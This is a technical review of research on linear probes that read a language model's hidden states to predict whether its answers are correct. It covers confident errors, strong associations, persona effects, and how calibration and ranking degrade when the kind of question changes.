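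Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether training on exact accuracy avoids this problem. They fine-tuned ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Each predictor combined a linear probe on the last layer with a small set of added weights that changed the hidden states, which gave it much more freedom than a correctness probe on an unchanged model.

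They compared the predictions with two quantities, both computed from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options:

accuracy = probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / ln(number of options)

Consistency has the same form as first-token confidence, but with the entropy H computed over the options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 0.97, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

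The questions covered science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic. Yax and colleagues held out whole categories for testing. In medicine, for example, they trained on 18 categories and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions. In arithmetic, they held out multiplication by a one-digit number, which is similar to the training categories of harder multiplication and one-digit addition and subtraction.

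Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the average correlation on held-out categories was 0.73. The table shows what the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated with. Yax and colleagues separately retrained the predictor with the probe at the middle of the network.

| Test questions | Probe position | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
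|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Last layer | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Medicine | Middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | Last layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic | Middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On medical questions, the regression's predictions tracked the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy, even though the regression was trained to predict accuracy. The predictions were far too high for many questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

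On arithmetic, the last-layer predictions matched accuracy almost perfectly, so the predictor could detect firm errors. But when predictors trained on arithmetic were tested on the medical and academic questions, their predictions followed consistency more than accuracy. Yax and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the training questions, using a separate model that places similar texts close together. The further away a question was, the more the prediction tended to resemble consistency instead of accuracy.

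The order of learning was similar for the medical and academic questions. The predictions first followed consistency on both training and test questions. With longer training, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a predictor learns the model's accuracy on familiar material much as an outside observer could, by seeing which questions the model gets right. The predictor would then be learning how hard particular kinds of question are for this model.

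Moving the probe from the last layer to the middle left its relationship with consistency nearly intact but removed most of its advantage in tracking accuracy on arithmetic. This is evidence against the explanation that a last-layer probe might pick up consistency only because the model computes its option probabilities there, so consistency is about to appear in the output.

If the predictions correlate more with consistency than with correctness, consistency is the dominant signal, but the predictions may still contain other information about correctness. A predictor that recognised only a few of the wrong answers a model gives consistently would still correlate more with consistency.

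This result comes from fine-tuning, so it isn't direct evidence about a logistic regression on an unchanged model. But it makes such a probe less likely to detect confident errors on unfamiliar questions, because more flexible predictors trained on exact accuracy targets mostly failed to. The result also applies only to readings taken before the model answers. A reading taken afterward can use the particular answer the model chose, so it might do better.

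### Errors that come from strong associations

Some confident errors arise because the wrong answer is strongly associated with words in the question. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model was asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, "computer scientist" appears with the association far more often than with the academy.

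To control the strength of such associations, Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, employer and other attributes, and trained small language models on texts describing half of them. They used a parameter, ρ, to set how often a person's surname determined an attribute. Surnames were unrelated to attributes at ρ = 0, while at ρ = 0.9 the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time and the attribute was random otherwise.

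They then asked for the birthplaces of people from the training texts and of new people created by changing a middle name. Detectors had to tell the two sets of answers apart. Several detectors, including linear probes on the hidden states, worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ increased. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

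The fall makes sense, because a model that can infer most birthplaces from surnames has less need to store facts about individuals and can answer confidently about someone it has never encountered. But the labels record whether the person appeared in training, not whether the answer was correct, and a person who doesn't exist has no correct birthplace. The experiment is therefore closer to testing whether a probe can detect familiar people than whether it can detect correct answers.

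The test on SimpleQA uses real errors. Wang and colleagues took each model's most common answer out of ten samples and measured its association with the question by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They then sorted the answers into five groups by this measure. Answers with stronger associations had higher stated confidence and more agreement between samples. For the two models they tested with internal detectors, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector got worse as association increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

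The probes' performance fell along with that of the confidence measures, which suggests that both relied on much the same signal. If the probes had detected correctness separately from confidence, their performance should have fallen less. This evidence is indirect because strongly associated answers may also differ from the others in topic or in how often they are right, and co-occurrence on Wikipedia is only a rough measure of what a model has learned.

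Wang and colleagues also prove a related result for a simplified kind of regression model. If the model fits its training data and generalises well, it will be confident about new examples that involve a strong association, including exceptions to it, so no fixed confidence threshold can pick out the exceptions. The proof covers only detectors based on output confidence. Hidden states could still contain information that identifies the exceptions.

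### Errors the model makes despite knowing the answer

Whether anything in the hidden state could reveal a confident error may depend on why the model made it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, divide errors by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one:

| | Certain | Not certain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Contradicts its own knowledge | Fails to retrieve the answer reliably |
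| Doesn't know it | Has learned something false, or invents an answer firmly | Guesses |

When a model gives a wrong answer despite having learned the right one, its hidden states may contain signs of the conflict that a probe could detect. If it never learned the right answer, its hidden states contain nothing that contradicts the wrong one.

Simhi and colleagues tested what three models with seven to nine billion parameters knew by asking each question six times. They counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right and unknown if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, about 66% of questions were known and 30% unknown. They then asked the known questions again with different prompts, some of which told the model to be accurate. The models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions, another factual dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, for example,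 had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

Simhi and colleagues report that the models were certain in 9% to 43% of these errors. Error-reduction methods that worked well on average did disproportionately badly on the errors made with certainty. Probes trained specifically on such cases did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods. The gain is small, but it suggests that the hidden states contain some usable information about these cases.

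Another experiment supports the distinction between the two causes. Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations during generation from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on unknown ones. Even the smaller figure means that six failures don't prove that a model doesn't know the answer. *Inside-Out* provides stronger evidence of this, because its probe sometimes ranked the right answer first when 1,000 attempts had failed to produce it.

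A linear probe trained to detect errors on known questions under one style of prompt lost less than five percentage points when tested under the others. Different models rarely made these errors on the same questions, so a probe on one model's hidden states would probably miss many of another model's, even though it can predict the other model's errors in general fairly well. Questions that the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another are worth adding to a probe's training data. They provide confident errors that are too rare in ordinary datasets and whose cause a probe has some chance of detecting.

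### What the probe may be reading, and whether the model uses it

A probe applied before the model answers may be detecting how familiar the names in the question are to the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They found some directions that were active for people, films and other entities the model could recall facts about, and others that were active for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar entities, or invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

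A model's familiarity with a subject would help a probe predict correctness on datasets that mix famous and obscure subjects, such as PopQA. But familiarity can't identify errors about well-known subjects, because a model can be familiar with a person and still get a particular fact about them wrong. A probe that detected only familiarity would give similar scores to an easy question and a hard question about the same famous scientist.

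The familiarity directions appear to affect the model's behaviour, but as Alain and Bengio warned, a probe can easily read information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this for probes that classify statements as true or false. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to adopt the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The probes' readings shifted in the same direction.

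Removing these directions reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. If the models had used them to decide their answers, removing them should have eliminated most of the effect. For instance, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

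Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A hidden state can also store the same information more than once, as in Jiang's example of a value with two copies. Removing one copy would then change little, even if the model used the information.

Other experiments have changed what models say by moving hidden states along a truth direction instead of removing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites 2023 work by Li, Patel and colleagues in which this made models more truthful. The two findings are compatible because moving hidden states along a direction tests whether doing so can change the answer, while removing the direction tests whether the model needs it to produce its usual answer.

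A correctness probe can predict errors from a signal the model doesn't use, as long as that signal correlates with errors. The persona experiment tested the truth of supplied statements, not the model's own answers, but the probe's readings changed with the assigned role even though the facts stayed the same. A correctness probe trained on ordinary questions might likewise give high scores to wrong answers that fit a persona, so anyone who assigns the model a role should test the probe with that role in the prompt.

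## How well probes work on new kinds of question

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out questions from the dataset they trained it on. In practice, people use the probe on other questions, which can differ from the training data in several ways. Some of these distribution shifts make only the probe's probabilities less accurate, while others also make it worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

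| What changes | Example | Ranking | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of right answers | The model gets 30% right instead of 70% | Unaffected if nothing else changes | Wrong |
| Wording | Patients' messages instead of textbook prose | Usually somewhat worse | Often badly wrong |
| Topic, in the same format | Cities instead of general trivia | Often nearly as good | Often wrong |
| Answer format | Multiple choice instead of short answers | Often much worse | Often wrong |
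| Kind of task | Multi-step mathematics instead of factual recall | Often close to chance | Unreliable |

These are tendencies, and most real changes combine several of them.

### When only the rate of right answers changes

Suppose a probe is trained and calibrated on data where the model is right 70% of the time, then used on data where the model is right 30% of the time. Suppose also that only this proportion changes, so the hidden states for right answers have the same distribution in both datasets, as do those for wrong answers.

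The odds that an answer is right are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds change by the same factor for every answer:

new odds = old odds × (0.3/0.7) / (0.7/0.3) = old odds × 0.184

An answer with a stated probability of 0.80 has odds of 4. Its new odds are 0.73, or a probability of 0.73/1.73 = 0.42. A stated 0.90 should be 0.62, and a stated 0.50 should be 0.16. A system that shows every answer with a stated probability above 0.75 would now show some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

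The AUROC stays the same because it doesn't depend on how many right and wrong answers there are. Adding ln(0.184), about −1.69, to the bias b corrects the probabilities. A probe trained on artificially balanced data needs the same kind of correction.

When the share of correct answers changes, other things usually change too. If it drops from 70% to 30%, the new questions are probably harder, and the model may be less confident in its correct answers to hard questions than in its correct answers to easy ones. In that case the probe's AUROC can also change.

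### When the hidden states change

A new format or writing style can move all the hidden states at once. If it adds the same vector m to each of them, the probe's total becomes

w·(h + m) + b = (w·h + b) + w·m

If a new question format adds the same vector m to every hidden state, a probe with weights w shifts every score by w·m. The ranking of the new answers doesn't change, but their probabilities all rise or all fall, and a fixed threshold may put nearly every answer on the same side. If a system mixes old and new formats, the ranking gets worse, because the shift raises or lowers the scores of the new-format answers whether or not they are correct.

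A probe ranks the answers to new questions less accurately when the right and wrong ones differ along a different direction from the one it learned. To see how much less accurately, suppose that the hidden states of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 (an identity covariance matrix), and that the two means are 2 apart. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining the means, so that c is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles.

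Along the probe's direction, the averages are only 2c apart. The score of a random right answer minus that of a random wrong one therefore has a mean of 2c and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so

AUROC = Φ(2c/√2) = Φ(1.41c)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Cosine | Angle | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.76 |
| 0.15 | 81° | 0.58 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 |

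Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore clear evidence that the directions for two kinds of question are related, but a probe trained on one kind would still be almost useless on the other. If the cosine were negative, the probe would rank answers worse than chance.

### From trivia to other subjects

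Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well a direction learned from trivia questions works on other questions. For each of six models, they computed a difference-of-means direction from hidden states at the end of TriviaQA questions. They chose the layer using a separate part of TriviaQA, then applied the direction unchanged to five other sets of questions.

The baseline is a logistic regression trained on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, which reflect only the question's text. The table gives AUROCs, with averages over the six models.

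| Test questions | Direction, lowest to highest | Direction, average | Question embedding, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| A notable person's birth year | 0.68–0.83 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Single sums, such as 531 times 955 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
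| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The question embeddings did slightly better than the hidden states on TriviaQA and worse on every other dataset except GSM8K, where neither method worked well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that carries over to other datasets and that the text alone doesn't provide. But the comparison changes the method as well as the input, because the hidden states were used with a difference of means and the embeddings with a fitted regression. A difference of means is less able to fit quirks of TriviaQA, so part of the hidden states' advantage may come from the method.

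They also describe the failure on GSM8K as a gap between factual and arithmetic correctness. But in their own results, the trivia direction predicted correctness well on single sums, so the number of steps is a more likely obstacle than the subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar limit in telling true statements from false ones. Directions learned from simple facts worked on other facts but did much worse on statements that required counting, and their performance fell quickly once an arithmetic expression had more than one operation.

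GSM8K was also an unusually hard target in this experiment. The example answers in the prompt contained only a final number, and the models got 11% to 44% of the problems right. Adding more trivia questions left the AUROC near chance. A direction fitted to GSM8K itself reached an accuracy of 65% to 67%, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. The hidden states therefore contain a weak signal for these problems that the trivia direction misses.

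A direction can still rank answers well on a new kind of question even when its cut-off no longer works. For Ministral 8B, the direction fitted to TriviaQA ranked answers about cities with an AUROC of 0.84. With the TriviaQA cut-off as well, accuracy was 50%, compared with 77% for a direction and cut-off fitted to the city questions. These accuracies appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so 50% means that the cut-off classified nearly all the answers the same way. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on the city questions was 62% with the TriviaQA direction and cut-off and 78% with ones fitted to the city questions.

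The signal that carries over to new kinds of question may be the model's confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and those questions had lower scores than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. Among Mistral's answers about birth years, the highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers included near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for the writer A. A. Milne. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest reading the direction as a measure of confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as wrong when fitting the direction, which partly explains why those questions had low scores.

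### New topics and new answer formats

Srey and colleagues compared how well probes work on a new topic with how well they work on a new answer format. They used seven datasets in three groups: short answers (TriviaQA, PopQA and the science set SciQ), yes-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (ARC and CommonsenseQA). They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of input taken from hidden states, token probabilities and attention, then tested each probe on the datasets it was not trained on. The table gives average AUROCs for six of the inputs with Qwen3-8B.

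| Input to the probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Final-layer embedding at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Highest token probability | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The lookback ratio measures how each attention head divides its attention between the prompt and the answer generated so far. Internal variance consists of only three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden state varies from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the token probabilities.

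The final-layer embedding did well on new topics but poorly on new formats. One likely reason is that the hidden state at the end of an answer strongly reflects whether the answer is a name, a letter or "yes", so a probe trained on one kind learns little about the others. But the groups differ in more than format. For example, BoolQ supplies a passage to read, and StrategyQA requires several facts. Kapoor and colleagues isolated the effect of format better by using the same exam questions with and without answer options, and their classifier on the unchanged model also transferred poorly.

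Internal variance lost almost no accuracy on new datasets, but this evidence is too weak to justify adopting it. One of its two measures of variation had a higher AUROC on new datasets (0.72 in the same format and 0.66 in a new one) than on held-out answers from its own dataset (0.53, averaged over several models). The change of questions can't have improved the measure itself. Srey and colleagues explain that a probe with a single input learns little more than whether high values are good or bad, and can get this wrong on a small dataset. The transfer results also come from one run per setting, and the ranking of the inputs changed considerably with Gemma-3-12B.

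The prompt affects a probe's performance even on the same dataset. When Srey and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, the models were no less accurate, but the probes generally got worse. Longer reasoning reversed some of this decline. On competition mathematics problems, however, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and its probes' performance. A probe's AUROC on short direct answers is therefore a poor guide to its performance when the same model explains its reasoning.

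Probes trained on a model judge's grades did better than probes trained on word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L). The judge also supplied the test labels, which favours probes trained on its grades. However, it was much closer to human grading than ROUGE-L was, agreeing with a person on 94% of SciQ answers compared with 55%.

### From short answers to long texts

Srey and colleagues then tested a much bigger change by training probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets and using those probes to check individual claims in longer texts. The models wrote these texts about people, books, cities, inventions and other subjects. One language model split the texts into claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The table gives average AUROCs over eight other sets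 of texts.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer embedding, trained on short answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Final-layer embedding, trained on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal variance, trained on short answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Token entropy did at least as well as every probe in the table and needed no labels. Anyone who can read hidden states can also compute the entropy. For the final-layer embedding, this makes it hard to defend Srey and colleagues' claim that probes trained on short answers are a useful starting point when the new texts have no labels.

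The probes trained on biographies did much worse on claims about other subjects from the same set, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, even though the format stayed the same. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the judge had reference documents for those biographies but not for the other texts. The rate of true claims also changed, from 33% in Qwen's biographies to between 67% and 89% elsewhere. This change alone could not affect the AUROC, but it would make the probe's probabilities far too low.

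### New wording

Most transfer experiments change the topic, the wording and the dataset together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto tried to separate the effects of these changes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote each pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's message, a clinician's shorthand notes and casual internet language.

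Four models with two to eight billion parameters received each question and answer, followed by a request to say whether the answer was medically correct. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of this prompt, trained only on the textbook versions. Because it classified supplied answers rather than the model's own, the results are more useful for comparing kinds of change than for predicting how well a probe would score on the model's own answers.

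| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.031 |
| The three other writing styles | 0.095 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

The average AUROC fell from 0.78 on textbook prose to 0.73 on patients' messages, 0.70 on casual language and 0.63 on clinical notes. These figures use the best layer for each style, chosen on the test data, which makes the fall look smaller than it would be in practice. With a single layer chosen on textbook prose alone, the average fall was 0.160.

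Changing the dataset hurt the probe's performance more than changing the specialty or style of the questions. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues expanded 100 of MedMCQA's short questions into longer cases like those in MedQA, leaving the answers unchanged. The AUROC only went from 0.561 to 0.559, so the format of the questions was probably not the cause. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.727. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from how MedMCQA's items were constructed, most plausibly from the wrong options.

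Answer length could also be part of the explanation. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and word count alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 in the rewritten data, compared with 0.52 in the original MedMCQA. A probe that had partly learned length would therefore do worse on the original answers and better on the rewritten ones, as happened here.

Length can't fully explain the probes' performance. Mishra and colleagues also built pairs of right and wrong claims that differed by only a few words, based on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. Word count could not distinguish right from wrong claims in these pairs, but the probes for the two larger models had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70. The probes for the two smaller models had AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.61.

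Changes in writing style harmed the probe's probabilities more than its ranking of answers. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' messages, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual language. A cut-off of 0.64 would have accepted too many answers in clinical notes and rejected too many in casual language. Within each style, the scores shifted up or down together, much as they do when a constant vector is added to every hidden state.

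The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341, and Platt scaling fitted separately to each style reduced it to 0.135. The change of style accounts for only part of the original error, because the ECE was already 0.231 on textbook prose. The probes used scikit-learn's default penalty with 800 training examples and up to 4,096 dimensions, which tends to produce extreme probabilities. The 0.135 is hard to interpret because it comes from about 100 examples per condition, and with so few, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would typically show an ECE of nearly 0.1.

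Asking the model directly, a method called P(True), was a little more robust than the probe. Its average fall across writing styles was 0.063, compared with 0.095 for the probe. On the two larger models, both methods had about the same overall AUROC.

Some small changes of wording can reverse a probe's prediction. The probe for Llama-3-8B gave a probability of 0.000 to the correct answer that the drug bromocriptine was not likely to have caused a patient's symptoms. Mishra and colleagues found several correct answers containing "not" among the probe's most confident mistakes. Most of the training answers were positive statements, so the probe may have learned to associate negation with wrong answers.

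### When the score comes from recognising the task

A probe trained on several tasks at once can get a high score that disappears when the mix of tasks changes. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025) found this in RAGTruth, a dataset that labels whether a document supports an answer. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. LLaMA-2-7B made unsupported claims in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

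Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It doesn't use the response's text or the model's internals. The table compares the rule's AUROC with published results for detectors that use hidden states or attention.

| Detector | AUROC, all tasks together |
|---|---|
| ReDeEP, version that scores chunks of text | 0.75 |
| ReDeEP, version that scores tokens | 0.73 |
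| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 |
| Flag every business description | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 |

ReDeEP, which combines attention with changes in the hidden states, was the leading method on this dataset. Within single tasks, its token version had AUROCs of 0.64 for answers, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions. A logistic regression on the final-layer embedding identified the business descriptions perfectly, so any probe trained on the mixture of tasks could use that information.

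Dubanowska and colleagues' own logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.80 on the mixture of three tasks, but only 0.64 to 0.69 on each task separately. If a company trained it on all three tasks and then used it only for summaries, its AUROC would be about 0.16 lower than on the mixture, even if the summaries were exactly like those in training.

They also report that none of the methods worked reliably outside its training data. Their logistic regression scored between 0.45 and 0.56 when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, and 0.51 overall when trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The cross-task result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes in that comparison scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on, which left little room for their scores to fall on other tasks.

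The reported AUROCs may also understate how well the probes rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For the logistic regression, they nearly equal the reported recall, which appears to be an average over the two classes. That would happen if the researchers had computed the AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. If so, some of the near-chance results could come from probes that still rank answers well but whose scores changed scale on the new questions, so that the old threshold no longer separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

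### One shared signal or several

This evidence could mean that hidden states contain a general but limited signal of correctness, or that they contain separate signals for separate tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue for separate signals. They trained logistic regressions on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to seven datasets and tested each one on the other datasets. Probes trained on any of three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) transferred to the other two. Probes trained on biology questions or on either of two sets of mathematics problems did not transfer well to other subjects.

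Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions and found that most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. They describe these directions as nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles), which is too strong, since a cosine of 0.5 still gave an AUROC of 0.76 in the worked example. They also fitted probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different datasets mostly used different entries of the hidden state.

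Two probes can have different weights and still pick up the same signal. In Jiang's example, a hidden state stores the same value twice, so each probe could use a different copy. Their directions would be at right angles, yet they would give every answer the same score. A better measure accounts for how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a cosine adjusted in this way explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred. The ordinary cosine explained 35% in Azizian and colleagues' data. The figures come from different data and aren't strictly comparable, but the ordinary cosine is clearly a rough guide.

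The transfer scores are more direct evidence of whether datasets share a signal for correctness. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance fell substantially whichever dataset was held out. Training on such a varied mixture should have picked up a strong universal signal. They also combined the directions from six datasets to get the best direction for the seventh, using the seventh's labels to choose the proportions, but this still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh alone. This rules out the idea that all of the useful signal is shared across datasets, though part of it may be.

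In both studies, one probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this as confirmation that general directions exist. Azizian and colleagues instead take it as a sign of separate directions, because adding up the seven probes' weights worked about as well. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another.

In the worked example, if the seven directions were at right angles and equally long, their sum would have a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with each of them, and the AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.70. But Azizian and colleagues saw only a slight loss. Either the directions had more in common than their cosines suggest, or the hidden states within each task varied little along the other tasks' directions.

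*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes a position between the two readings, proposing that some directions work for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds and some for only one. In support, it reports experiments that isolated directions of each type by erasing selected directions from the hidden states. These experiments concern the truth of statements, but the hypothesis also fits most of the results on models' own answers. Orgad and colleagues found transfer mainly between tasks that need similar skills, and Zhang and colleagues' probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but not from mathematics to logic puzzles.

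The evidence for a shared signal is strongest for short factual questions. The signal appears in results from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and from Azizian and colleagues, and in Srey and colleagues' tests on new datasets in the same format. It may reflect how readily the model can produce an answer in one step. That would explain why a direction learned from trivia also works for single sums but fails on word problems, where the hidden state at the end of the question doesn't yet contain information about how the calculation will turn out. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the shared signal is a form of confidence, and probes that rely on it will miss confident errors on new questions just as they do on familiar ones.

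## Preparing a probe for a change of questions

A researcher who expects new questions can change the probe's training data, labels or input, or collect some labels from the new questions.

| Remedy | What it requires beforehand | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Train on many datasets | Labelled answers from each | None |
| Balance the labels against confounds | Only the usual labels | One more word to process |
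| Use features that control the model's answer | Knowledge of how the model does the task, and hours of computing | Little for one method, many more runs of the model for the other |
| Refit or recalibrate | Labelled answers to the new questions | None |

### Training on many datasets

A probe trained on one dataset can rely on any feature that distinguishes right from wrong answers there, even if that feature doesn't help on other datasets. Training the probe on many datasets makes such features less useful.

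In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this idea on LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and kept three kinds for testing: short factual questions, summaries, and choosing how a story or sentence continues. The table gives a logistic regression's average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score about 50%.

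| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% |
| 41 datasets from the other 14 kinds of task | 69% |
| All of the datasets, including the test datasets' own training data | 79% |
| None (asking the model whether the answer is correct) | 65% |

The variety of training datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so roughly 400 labels could replace more than 30,000.

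The 69% probably overstates what a correctness probe would achieve. In both the training and test datasets, GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, while the right answers came from the original datasets. A probe that learned to recognise GPT-4's style would therefore seem to transfer. Liu and colleagues also used the outputs of selected attention heads, and probes on ordinary hidden states scored at least three points lower.

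*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with newer models. It compares a probe trained only on TruthfulQA with one trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
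| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The gain may come from training on a similar dataset rather than from variety. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice sets, so a probe tested on one had the other in its training data, and that one dataset alone might have worked just as well. Cho and colleagues report single-dataset results only for TruthfulQA, an unusual set built around popular misconceptions. They also left HaluEval out of the average because its format is so different. The TruthfulQA probe scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The 0.99 is also suspect because the wording of HaluEval's answers nearly reveals the labels.

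The GPT-2 models gained almost nothing. They are smaller than the others and have no instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

Both studies used supplied answers. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on a model's own answers to six datasets, performance on the seventh still fell substantially. Mixing datasets is worth doing because it takes little effort, but the probe still needs to be tested on the new questions. Each dataset should contribute equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that knowing which dataset a question came from doesn't help predict whether the answer is correct.

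### Labels that balance out confounds

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove confounds while training on a single dataset. They sampled 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and graded them by approximate string matching. They then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the word correctly described the answer.

| Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Added word | Label |
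|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | 1 |
| Canberra | False | 0 |
| Sydney | True | 0 |
| Sydney | False | 1 |

They balanced the four classes, so half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have the label 1. Even if wrong answers tend to be longer, neither length alone nor the added word alone predicts the label.

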